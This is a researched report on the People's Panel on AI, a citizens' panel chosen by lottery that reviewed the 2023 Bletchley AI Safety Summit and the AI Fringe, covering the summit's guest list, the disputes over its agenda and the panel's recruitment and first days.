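# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

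## What were the Bletchley summit, the AI Fringe and the People's Panel?

The People's Panel on AI was a citizens' panel that met in London from 31 October to 3 November 2023, the week of the first AI Safety Summit. Its eleven members came from across England and were chosen by lottery. *Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, two of the organisers, mentions retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners among them. The members listened to public talks, questioned researchers, tried AI tools and watched the livestream from the summit. On the last day they presented recommendations to an audience from government, business, universities and charities.

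None of the panel's members took part in the summit, which the UK government held for invited guests at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site. The panel was based at the AI Fringe, a separate event that companies, universities and charities held the same week. Both the Fringe and the panel began as responses to the summit, particularly to how its hosts had defined its subject.

### The summit

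Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while visiting Washington for talks with President Biden. The UK Government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from the week before, in which dozens of experts had compared AI's danger to humanity with that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. It also quoted approving remarks from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products the summit would discuss. The remit was still loose in June, when the plan was for countries to consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems".

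By the autumn the frontier had moved to the centre. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the hosts published five objectives on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them
- a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
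- areas for joint safety research, including ways to evaluate what models can do, and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the summit, explained its terms in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for outsiders. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition has no fixed threshold, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. Officials also allowed for some narrow systems, built for a single task, that might be dangerous.

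Within that field, the hosts picked out two kinds of risk. One was misuse, where someone uses a model to help carry out, for example, a biological attack, a cyber attack or the sabotage of critical systems. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with the values and intentions of the people responsible for it. This report calls these two kinds of risk frontier risk, as opposed to the present harms of AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions or damage through social media.

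Sunak (2023) argued for this focus in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society six days before the summit. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it altogether. He told listeners not to lose sleep over that last possibility, and admitted that some experts think it will never happen. But he said leaders had to act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and so many AI developers were themselves giving the warning. He added that the only organisations testing these models for safety were the ones building them, and that only governments could properly assess a threat to national security.

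DSIT did not deny that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation mattered, but argued that a summit on them would duplicate existing work. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already addressing these issues abroad, as was the programme that followed the government's white paper on AI regulation at home. This argument is fair to the extent that those processes were making progress, though a meeting of world leaders attracts attention that an OECD committee does not. Some guests apparently shared this reservation. The UK Government recorded that participants on both days wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and saw no need to choose between the two.

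On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement in which they recognised that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study and address the danger together. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also covers fairness, privacy and bias, which the signatories called critically important, but its closing agenda focuses on frontier risk. The meeting also produced an agreement on testing new models before their release and another on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

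DSIT had planned for around 100 participants, to keep the discussion small, and afterwards counted about 150 representatives. People argued over who attended. Everyone else could join question-and-answer sessions on X with Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and on LinkedIn with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, or watch a livestream of the keynote speeches. DSIT also arranged workshops with four national bodies, but these too were largely for specialists. Davies (2023) remarked in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that the official engagement had involved few, if any, direct discussions with members of the public.

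### The Fringe

In Britain, a "fringe" is a loose programme of events held around a festival or party conference. The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, with its main stage at the British Library in London and other events around the country. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists a theme for each day. The first two themes were widening the conversation and what AI safety means in practice. Wednesday covered biology, culture and climate, Thursday covered work, law and democracy, and Friday covered what should come next.

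The consultancy Milltown Partners organised the AI Fringe, according to Neff (2023), who describes speaking there in *AI Safety Summit Diary*. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the organisers' report from early 2024, lists two dozen partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, the law firm Clifford Chance, Mozilla, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The report gives three goals for the event, which were to bring together the views of industry, civil society and academia; to offer a platform to all communities, including those usually left out of such discussions; and to improve understanding of AI so that organisations can benefit from it.

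The Fringe had no formal tie to the summit, but they shared some supporters, and the Fringe was not a protest. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and the trade association techUK all backed the Fringe and had also hosted official workshops for DSIT. Another founding partner was Faculty, an AI company whose chief executive had said in the government's June announcement that the UK was well placed to lead on the technology and to foster international collaboration. In Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), co-founder Angie Ma said the government was right to focus on the most recent advances, and added that a summit of this kind can only include a limited number of people.

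The Fringe broadened the discussion. Lex Harrison of Milltown Partners later recalled, at a discussion that Connected by Data (2024) wrote up, that the aim from the start had been to get people talking about AI's current effects on society, and not purely about existential harms. The Fringe was also easier to attend than the summit. For instance, the debate on AI and good work that the British Academy held with University College London on the opening day was free and open to the public, according to the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. Still, the organisers set out to collect the views of three groups: industry, civil society and academia. Anyone outside these groups could come and listen, but would have had no organised way of responding.

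### Connected by Data and the panel

Connected by Data, a British campaign set up as a non-profit company in March 2022, supplied one. It wants communities to have a powerful say in decisions about data. Its founder, Jeni Tennison, launched it with a post, *Connected by data* (2022), which starts from the claim that data and AI "are not working for us at the moment". A year later, the group argued in its *Global Digital Compact Consultation Input Submission* (2023), sent to a United Nations consultation, that the rules for data take too little account of its "relational qualities" and of collective harms. Data about one person often reveals something about others, so asking each individual for consent does not settle who stands to gain or lose. Tennison and Davies apply the same thinking to AI, arguing that moral authority over how a technology is used should lie with the people it affects,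 not the firms that sell or install it. Foundations fund the work, and Connected by Data's *About us* lists the grants, including $250,000 from the Omidyar Network.

So the convenors had a firm view about public participation before they recruited anybody, which is relevant to interpreting the panel's own views on the subject.

Computer Weekly described the panel as an experiment and partly a response to the summit's narrow focus. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in civic lotteries, drew twelve names, and eleven of those people took part in London. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research firm, facilitated the discussions. According to Connected by Data, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, the Mozilla Foundation and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery funded the panel, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. According to Hopkins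 Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all*, the members' brief was to attend, observe and discuss key events at the Fringe, then produce a public report with their verdict on AI and recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. Tennison and Davies add that the members also had to compare what they heard with their own hopes and expectations, and imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI.

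The Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI is a different body. It began in July 2022 with roadshows in Salford and Stockport, where Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine residents to question businesses and researchers about their AI products.

### Choosing citizens by lot

Sortition means choosing people by lot for a civic task. The OECD traces the practice back to ancient Athens and the Venice of the doges, and its best-known surviving form is the jury. An English criminal court selects twelve people at random, presents evidence to them, has them deliberate in private and accepts their decision, although none of them need know any law. The panel's members compared themselves to jurors in their recommendations, published in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), observing that citizens can do jury service and so are "already trusted to make life-impacting and significant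 decisions".

Unlike jurors, who are compelled to serve, the panel's members had volunteered. Nobody was obliged to act on their conclusions, whereas a jury's verdict has legal force. A jury also answers a much narrower question, whether the prosecution has proved its case, and leaves others to decide what the law should be.

The charity Involve describes how organisers in Britain usually fill a citizens' assembly, the larger relative of such a panel. They send 5,000 to 10,000 letters to random postcodes. People who are willing to come register and give some details about themselves, and a second draw, from this pool, picks the final group. (For the People's Panel the Sortition Foundation wrote to an opt-in list instead.)

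That second draw is a stratified selection. The organisers decide beforehand how many places should go to, for example, each age group and region, then draw people at random within those limits. A group this small needs the limits. If a plain lottery picked twelve people from a population split evenly between men and women, nine or more would be of the same sex about one time in seven. Fixing the numbers prevents such imbalances for every listed trait, but not for traits nobody thought to list, and it cannot bring in people who never answer invitations. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, concedes that random selection is not a statistically perfect method, but maintains that it yields a more diverse group than any other way of recruiting.

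Political scientists use the term deliberative mini-public for a group chosen like this that learns about an issue, discusses it and gives a considered view. The term covers everything from a citizens' jury of a dozen people to an assembly of a hundred or more. The method had already been applied to AI before 2023. The Data Justice Lab (2022) mentions a 2019 citizens' jury in Manchester that considered AI decision-making in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. In an ordinary public meeting or open consultation, by contrast, participants select themselves, which, as Carnegie UK notes, favours people with the time, resources or motivation to turn up.

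An opinion poll also avoids that problem, but it measures something different. A pollster puts short questions to perhaps a thousand people and reports what they think that day, even if they have never considered the matter before. The margin of error is about three percentage points with a thousand respondents but would be about thirty with eleven, so the panel's views can't usefully be converted into percentages of the public. A mini-public can show what people conclude, and why, after they have heard evidence and listened to one another. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*, promised "the considered opinion of individuals" and claimed that it would go deeper than polling. In the discussion that Connected by Data wrote up, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw a use for both large surveys, which capture the attitudes of many people, and deliberation, which suits questions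 where one good has to be traded against another. The weakness of deliberation is that the answer may depend on who does the explaining, which is largely not a problem for polls because they explain very little.

Connected by Data calls its own version a deliberative review, in which a mini-public observes a debate or event, questions the people involved and assesses it in public. Under the OECD's definition, public authorities normally use a civic lottery when they want help with a policy problem, but no authority had asked for the People's Panel. Connected by Data accepted that a review might not make its members decision-makers, and hoped they would influence the people who do decide. It also wants the hosts of suitable events to pay for reviews from their own budgets, since a review costs a small fraction of what the event does.

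## Who was invited to Bletchley, and what did civil society object to?

DSIT published the guest list on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. Eight days earlier, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) had reported that the names were still secret and that The Citizens, a non-profit working on data rights and disinformation, had failed to obtain them. So when more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak on 30 October to complain about who would be at Bletchley, they had no official list to check. The published list supports some of their complaints better than others.

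### The guest list

The UK Government listed the organisations attending but not their delegates. The list had 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 governments besides the host, and 7 multilateral bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and the European Commission. That makes 120 entries for a meeting planned for about 100 people. These counts are only a rough guide to influence, since some delegates may have spoken much more than others.

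"Academia and civil society" covers a lot of ground. Sorted by their main work, the 46 come out roughly like this:

| Kind of organisation | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and parts of universities | 17 | Stanford, Birmingham, National University of Singapore |
| Academies, research institutes and research funders | 10 | Royal Society, Alan Turing Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
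| Groups mainly concerned with extreme risks from advanced AI | 7 | Centre for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Alignment Research Center |
| Groups mainly concerned with rights, fairness and present harms | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Mozilla Foundation |
| Think tanks and others | 5 | RAND, Brookings Institution, Partnership on AI |

Others might classify a few of these groups differently. Open Philanthropy, listed here with the extreme-risk groups, is a funder with many other interests. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a government funding body whose chair, Matt Clifford, was also helping to run the summit. Cohere for AI is the research arm of Cohere, which has its own entry under industry. But no plausible classification gives the extreme-risk groups a large majority over the critics of present-day AI. Two of the panel's backers,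 the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, also attended.

The industry entries include the leading model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta), chip designers, the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, and the defence contractors Palantir and Helsing. The trade association techUK and the small research groups Apollo Research and EleutherAI are also listed under industry, though they are not companies.

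The guest list included no trade unions, no consumer organisations and none of the big human rights campaigns, such as Amnesty International, Liberty or Privacy International. Many of the invited organisations studied how AI affects workers, patients or benefit claimants, but none was there as a body those people had joined or whose leaders they had elected.

DSIT had hinted at its criterion beforehand, when the UK Government wrote in its introduction to the summit that the guests would be those "who have already done thinking in this area". The area was frontier AI, so a university laboratory or a safety institute would easily qualify, but a union whose members' shifts are set by an algorithm could be excluded even if it knew a good deal about AI at work. Much of the quarrel that followed was about whether people should be invited because they understand the technology or because it affects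 them.

### The open letter

Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter of 30 October. Connected by Data also convened the panel that week. The TUC is a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members, and Open Rights Group campaigns on digital rights.

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names many of the signatories. They include Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists, along with the American federation AFL-CIO, which has 12.5 million members, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million in 167 countries and territories. Union officers signed on behalf of those members, most of whom will never have heard of the letter. Amnesty, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute also signed. Some recent government advisers did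 too, including Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. Lawrence was interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until the government disbanded the board in September.

In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They objected that the corporations building frontier systems "now seek to shape the rules". They also thought the agenda gave too much room to speculation about remote "existential risks", when AI was already harming millions of people "in the here and now".

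Their examples of present harms were:

- losing a job because an algorithm decided it
- unfair profiling for a loan on the basis of identity or postcode
- authoritarian biometric surveillance
- predictive policing, which they described as discredited
- small businesses and artists squeezed out while a handful of technology companies gain power

The letter gives no cases or figures for any of these. One signatory, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, gave some detail on surveillance when the summit opened. It pointed out that the policing minister was pressing forces in England and Wales to double their use of retrospective facial recognition, which matches stored images against police databases. It also cited a warning from the government's biometrics commissioner that police still held millions of images of innocent people, more than a decade after being told to delete them.

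The signatories asked that communities exposed to AI harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work to follow. They also argued that fixing today's problems would provide a basis for managing future ones. This is plausible where the same tools serve both purposes, such as independent testing or rules on who is liable when a system fails. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because security agencies hold most of the relevant knowledge and a better law on loan decisions would not help much.

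### Was the summit closed?

The summit was by invitation only, and the public could watch just the keynote speeches. The signatories acknowledged that civil society had some involvement, but called it "selective and limited".

Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, quoted in the same announcement, went further and accused the government of excluding people who were experiencing harms and "other critical expert and activist voices". The claim about critical voices is too strong, because AI Now, a New York institute that is among the industry's sharpest critics, and Mozilla both signed the letter and were on the guest list. ARTICLE 19 hinted that ministers had picked their guests to avoid awkward questions about surveillance, but the guest list also included the Algorithmic Justice League, which made its name by exposing bias in facial recognition.

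The better evidence for the charge comes from people who were invited. During the summit, a dozen civil society participants issued a joint statement, published as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wrote that the organisers had asked only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI, and that the views of "a limited few" could not stand in for the communities affected, particularly those outside the richer countries. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the signatories included Marietje Schaake, who had chaired one of the summit's roundtables, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks. So the complaint was not limited to people who had been left out or who thought the agenda was wrong.

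MPs took up the point a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Dawn Butler told Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that the press had "massively oversold" a split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical groups worried about extinction, and that the published list fitted neither description. He was right about that, as the seven entries on each side suggest. But his answer was about the groups' ideas, whereas the unions had objected that nobody had asked the people who work under these systems. He gave no reason for leaving them out.

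### Did large companies dominate?

Industry had a third of the entries on the participant list, slightly fewer than academia and civil society. No company executive chaired any of the eight roundtables on the first day. The chairs were ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and four people from research or non-profit bodies. Nor do the published summaries seem to favour industry. The summary of the session on what developers should do, which Michelle Donelan chaired, describes company safety policies as "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards and regulation.

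Evidence from the second day supports the charge more strongly. Clifford told the committee that this day had a separate invitation list. Sunak chaired a session for like-minded governments and nine developers: seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus the French firm Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. There they reached the agreement on testing new models before release. Donelan chaired a parallel meeting for ministers of all 28 countries, including China.

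At least one critic spoke that day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Amba Kak (2023) warned government leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She argued that data, computing power, talent and capital were concentrated in a few firms that had profited from surveillance. This is a different concern from having too many executives in the room. A government that accepts those firms as the main experts on AI risk may end up with rules that suit them.

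Clifford, who ran a company that invests in technology start-ups, rejected the suggestion that the industry had bent the rules to its own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. He argued that the summit had put the burden on the few firms building unusually powerful systems and had spared small businesses. That is partly fair, but the burden was voluntary, and when Butler pressed him he conceded that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". The large firms did not need to dominate the guest list to have the most power, because nothing could be tested without their agreement.

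### Did the summit neglect present harms?

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with the roundtable chairs, describes four sessions on risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability and loss of control. The fourth, which Schaake chaired, covered risks from bringing frontier AI into society, including crime, election disruption and global inequality.

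Her summary describes the societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", using the word "existential" from the other side of the debate. Its recommendations are fairly ordinary. Governments should clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and should use their own purchasing to put good evaluation into practice. Tests of a model should cover its social effects in the setting where people use it, and should continue after release. Governments should also involve a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, for example on advisory boards. The session on science, under the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, also ended with a call to hear from the public.

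Clifford also cited a presentation on bias as evidence. The government's new AI Safety Institute opened each roundtable with a presentation, and in this one it showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the person asking was working class.

The summit did address social harm, and the signatories did not quite claim otherwise. But the roundtable answered only part of their objection, because it covered only frontier AI. Software that scores loan applications, ranks warehouse workers or predicts burglaries is usually much simpler, built for one job and often years old. Nearly all the harms listed in the letter were therefore outside the scope of even the roundtable, the session closest to them. The civil society participants at the summit made this point in their joint statement. The version published as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil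 society groups in statement calling for regulation* begins with systems that affect workers' pay and decide who gets social benefits.

The signatories overreached in the other direction by treating the agenda as if it were all about existential risk. They did not mention misuse, which was half of what the hosts meant by frontier risk. The roundtable on misuse concluded that the best systems of 2023 already made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to mount cyber attacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The session on loss of control was more tentative than a reader of the letter would expect. According to its summary, current models posed no existential risk, it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that escaped human control, and there was not enough evidence to rule this out.

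Some of the government's partners shared the signatories' unease about the summit's emphasis. DSIT held a roundtable on 12 October with the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) records the Academy's warning that highlighting speculative, long-term risks could make people doubt that anyone was dealing with present ones. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Washington think tank CSIS also found that the summit had pushed long-term risk to the forefront, but still judged it a substantive contribution.

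### The government's case

DSIT's basic defence was that a two-day meeting had to be small to make progress, and that other forums already dealt with bias, misinformation and job losses. Sunak said the summit focused on extreme risks because a catastrophe would be grave, however unlikely, and because companies racing to build the best models fastest had a motive to skimp on safety. He also said that governments lacked a shared understanding of the dangers and could not work together until they had one. He thought it was too early to legislate for something nobody yet fully understood.

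Clifford also argued that waiting a year to assemble a more representative meeting would have had a downside. The model behind the paid version of ChatGPT had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected developers to release successors in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. Neither the government nor the companies could predict what those models would be able to do. He counted it as an achievement that China and the United States had signed the same text, but admitted that the text had to stay fairly general as a result. The summit's narrow subject probably helped the two countries agree.

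These are good reasons to limit numbers and focus the agenda, but they do not explain how DSIT allocated the places. The University of Oxford had three entries, two of them for departments, and Stanford had two. Replacing one of those with a union federation would have kept the meeting the same size. A federation would not have been obviously off topic either, since the summit had a session on what frontier AI would do to society.

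### What happened before the summit

The government also replied that it had already heard from people without a seat at the summit. It counted 24 events in the run-up, with ministers at most of them. Its partners were the four national bodies that hosted official workshops, the Founders Forum (a network for entrepreneurs) and the British Standards Institution. There were also roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks, and Donelan met a cross-section of civil society groups. In all, hundreds of people and organisations took part in what DSIT called a "truly inclusive public dialogue".

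The government consulted broadly among people with a professional interest. The British Academy's event, for example, was a private discussion between officials and academic experts. The government's account describes no event for ordinary citizens. The closest it comes is a brief mention of ministers meeting community groups, without details, and the online question sessions with Clifford and Donelan in October, which were open to anyone in the world. People who missed them could watch later and post comments. DSIT had written that frontier AI safety "is not merely a question for academics and technical experts", but letting people type questions under a minister's video did little to act on that. The summary does not show which points came from these sessions and which came from the roundtables, so readers cannot tell whether the public's questions made any difference.

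According to the government's summary, the experts broadly agreed with the summit's choice of risks but raised others, including deepfakes, discrimination and the effect on jobs. They also stressed the importance of hearing public views, and some thought citizen engagement was central to finding out how AI and society affect each other. At the British Academy's roundtable, participants feared a repeat of the backlash against genetically modified crops, which they blamed partly on poor public engagement. The officials running the programme thus heard several times, from guests they had chosen, that they should be talking to the public, but DSIT had left itself about two weeks to act on this advice.

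### How should an AI summit choose its guests?

The most detailed later work on how to choose summit participants is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It compares four methods. The host can decide, as the UK did, which is quick and lets the host match guests to the agenda, but invites suspicion of favouritism and means the participants may change at every summit. A fixed club of countries, admitted on criteria such as AI capability or regulation, provides continuity but risks being run by a few powerful states. Combining permanent members with guests chosen by the host is meant to provide the benefits of both, but is likely to cause some friction between the two groups. Admitting every country provides the most legitimacy but, according to the memo, tends to produce weak agreements.

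They recommended splitting the summit into two tracks. In the first, leading AI countries and companies would handle the governance of advanced AI, with the companies perhaps only as observers. In the second, a wider set of countries would discuss AI in the public interest, on an agenda set by the host.

The trade-off between breadth and results is a reasonable guess based on bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences, but the AI summits could hardly confirm it. Only Bletchley and its successor in Seoul had taken place when the memo came out, and according to the memo, both had the same 28 participants, so there was no larger AI summit to compare them with. Some people involved in the memo also had ties to its subject. Organisers of earlier summits contributed to a workshop for it, and two of its 30 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

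The memo's choice of participants is more awkward for the people who signed the open letter. All four models are ways of choosing countries, and none reserves a place for unions, campaigners or members of the public. Velasco and colleagues add companies because they build the systems and can carry out what governments agree, and note that including them is easy because there are only a handful. They mention civil society mainly as a possible source of parallel workstreams, and warn that outside members of a steering committee achieve little if they are only tokens. Under the two-track plan, wider social questions would go to the larger meeting while decisions about the most powerful systems stayed with the smaller one, which is close to the arrangement the signatories had objected to in 2023. The memo does suggest that hosts adopt a transparent process for choosing countries. If hosts did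 the same for everyone else, people could at least see the criteria before the summit began.

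## How were the panel members chosen, and what did they do all week?

About six weeks before the summit, Tim Davies of Connected by Data listened to a podcast about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. In Oregon, a group of randomly selected voters studies a measure on the state ballot and writes a short assessment for everyone else. According to Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes*, Davies sent round a rough concept note proposing that citizens review the summit and the Fringe in a similar way. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) summarises a later talk in which he explained that the Fringe was an attempt to make up for a closed summit but had ended up inviting mostly businesses and non-profits.

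### Six weeks to prepare

Macaulay, who ran the logistics, recalls in *Weeknotes* (2025) that Connected by Data had no money for the project when it started. Staff asked partners to lend rooms and funders to pay for hotels, food and travel. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) calls Mozilla the "anchor funder". Macaulay warns anyone planning something similar that hotels and caterers want full payment sooner when the booking is late, while a university can take some time to release a grant it has already agreed.

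She also had to find a firm to run the discussions, and did so by telephone because there was no time to wait for emails. The firm, Hopkins Van Mil, announced its role on 11 October, less than three weeks before the members arrived in London. It ran the deliberation, while Connected by Data raised the money, made the bookings, observed the sessions and wrote a daily bulletin. A week before the start, the two organisations were still swapping Fringe sessions in and out of the timetable, and each change could move lunch or leave a booked room empty.

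The panel's organisers had an advisory group that included Lex Harrison of Milltown Partners, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Richard Milne, deputy director of the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public. Connected by Data credits Harrison's team with being open to a panel at the Fringe, and the Kavli Centre ran one of the week's main activities. These connections probably made the short timetable possible. They also meant that an organiser of the Fringe was advising the people who had set up a panel to review it.

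The Ada Lovelace Institute paid an independent evaluator, who followed the panel during the week and collected outsiders' views through an anonymous survey. The job included helping the organisers adjust as they went along. By Thursday the evaluator was already calling the project "highly ambitious" and praising the team's flexibility.

Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, who runs Hopkins Van Mil, had worried that the process would be too rushed for proper deliberation. Afterwards she said that she had stuck to its principles, that the speed had created momentum, and that the intensity of the week had helped the members trust one another. She was judging her own work, but she thought well enough of the format to start using what she calls "lightning deliberation" in other projects.

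### The draw

The Sortition Foundation sent details of the panel to people who had already agreed to hear about such opportunities. Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that more than 490 expressed an interest, or about 40 for every place. The foundation then drew a stratified random sample of 12 from those who had expressed an interest.

Connected by Data set the parameters for the draw. Tennison and Davies list them as:

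- age, gender and ethnicity
- region, and whether the person lived in a rural or an urban area
- how deprived that area was
- how familiar the person was with AI

The organisers reserved places for beginners, which mattered because an invitation to spend four days on AI is likely to attract people who already follow the subject. The resulting group ranged from people who felt confident explaining how AI works to people who had hardly thought about it.

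The 12 members were evenly split by gender and aged between 22 and 70. Davies described their ethnic mix as broadly matching the UK population, whereas Macaulay says that the organisers asked for slightly more people from historically under-represented ethnic groups. Both can be true, because each member made up about 8% of the panel and one extra person could account for the difference. The panel's small size also limited stratification in other ways. England has nine regions, so if every region had a member, at least six of them had only one.

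Accounts differ on where the members came from. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public wrote that the foundation had selected them from across the UK, and one member later spoke of "all corners of the UK". But Macaulay says the parameters were for a representative English sample, and the organisers consistently say England in their bulletins. There is no sign that any member came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

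Connected by Data usually invites people through its own contacts, or their contacts, so the lottery was a change. Davies (2023) wrote in *Weeknotes* that selecting people this way "broke us away from the bubbles created by our existing networks".

All twelve members joined the first online meeting, but Macaulay mentions that some people dropped out after signing up, and so recommends paying members in stages. At the end, Davies thanked eleven members by name: Margaret, Joe, Ollie, June, Sharif, Janet, Elizabeth, Shanti, Ermias, Sallie and Adam.

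Connected by Data paid the panel members for their time and tried to minimise their out-of-pocket spending. A colleague of Macaulay's went along with a credit card to buy food, so that members would not have to pay and claim it back. Across this panel and a later one, her arrangements for individual members included help with Zoom, printed reading sent by post, particular seats on trains, vouchers instead of bank transfers and someone to meet them in London. Without such help, the people who find it hardest to attend may drop out of a varied group picked by lottery.

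### An evening on Zoom

The panel first met on Wednesday 25 October for a two-hour introduction on Zoom. Some members had used AI at work, planned a holiday with ChatGPT or filled in parts of a photograph with an AI tool. Others had never knowingly used AI.

The facilitators asked the panel members which AI issues were already on their minds. Most of the hopeful examples came from healthcare. Members worried about what social media algorithms show people, whether AI makes information easier to manipulate, how it will affect jobs, what happens when people come to rely on it and whether it could get into the wrong hands. Some wanted to find out more before saying anything. When the facilitators asked for one word to describe how members felt about AI that evening, the answers included "curious", "frightened", "practical" and "trepidation".

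### Four days in London

The members travelled to London on the morning of Tuesday 31 October and presented their conclusions early on the afternoon of Friday 3 November. Most accounts call this four days, but Macaulay calls it three, which is closer to the working time.

The panel members joined the rest of the audience for expert talks at the Fringe, and other experts came to talk to the panel itself.

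| Day | Occasion | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Fringe session | Nick Clegg (Meta), Madhumita Murgia (*Financial Times*) |
| Tuesday | Fringe session on AI safety | Nigel Shadbolt, Chloe Smith MP |
| Tuesday | Panel's own session | Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation) |
| Wednesday | Hopes and Fears Lab | Researchers working on AI and its effects |
| Wednesday | Fringe session on public voice | Speakers on public engagement with AI |
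| Thursday | Fringe session on the future of work | Speakers from universities, business, charities and the equality regulator |
| Thursday | Panel's own session | Katie Arthur (DSIT), Martin Tisné (Luminate), Jack Stilgoe (Responsible AI UK), Abigail Gilbert (Institute for the Future of Work) |
| Thursday | Fringe session on democracy | Ed Vaizey (House of Lords), Andy Parsons (Adobe), Seyi Akiwowo (Glitch), Gabriela Ramos (UNESCO), Marietje Schaake (Stanford) |

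None of the people named here came from a group mainly concerned with extreme risks from AI, which is relevant to how far readers can trust the panel's verdict on those risks.

On Tuesday, the panel began with AI that people already use or encounter, such as smart speakers, food delivery apps, social media and facial recognition. Davies noted that this gave members something to reason from when they got to newer systems. Their questions included whether smart speakers should have different default settings for recording, and what social media algorithms should be designed to achieve.

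They then went to the British Library for their first Fringe sessions. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, was Meta's head of global affairs. Shadbolt, a computer scientist, and Smith, who had briefly been technology secretary that year, discussed why the conversation about AI safety was happening now. Neff, who was in the audience, recorded Shadbolt's view that frontier models are not conscious and will not become so, and his argument that children need to learn a new kind of "digital civics".

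The members spent the last hour of the day reflecting, with help from Birhane, a researcher known for criticizing the data used to train AI. They talked about whether anyone can teach a machine common sense, and whether it could pick up the signals an interviewer gets from a candidate's body language. They also worried that training data would perpetuate inequality. One member said they had not expected "to have so much to say already".

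The summit opened at Bletchley on Wednesday, and the panel spent part of the morning trying ChatGPT. When someone asked who the prime minister was, it named Boris Johnson, with the caveat that its knowledge stopped in January 2022. Johnson had left office more than a year earlier, and Britain was on its second prime minister since. A language model learns from text that its developers collected up to a certain date, and it cannot report anything later unless they connect it to a live source such as a search engine. Many members found this one of the big surprises of the week, according to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*.

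The panel then had its own London session of the Hopes and Fears Lab, a pop-up cardboard set that an artist had designed for the Kavli Centre. The centre had run the lab on two double-decker buses in Cambridge a week earlier (Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, 2023). Each visitor picks a topic and talks with a researcher for 15 minutes, with a timer running. The London topics included health, work, creativity and truth. One London visitor, who had been sceptical about discussing AI and truth, talked for more than twice the allotted time. The Kavli Centre, which had an interest in the lab's success, says that several panel members called these conversations a highlight of the week.

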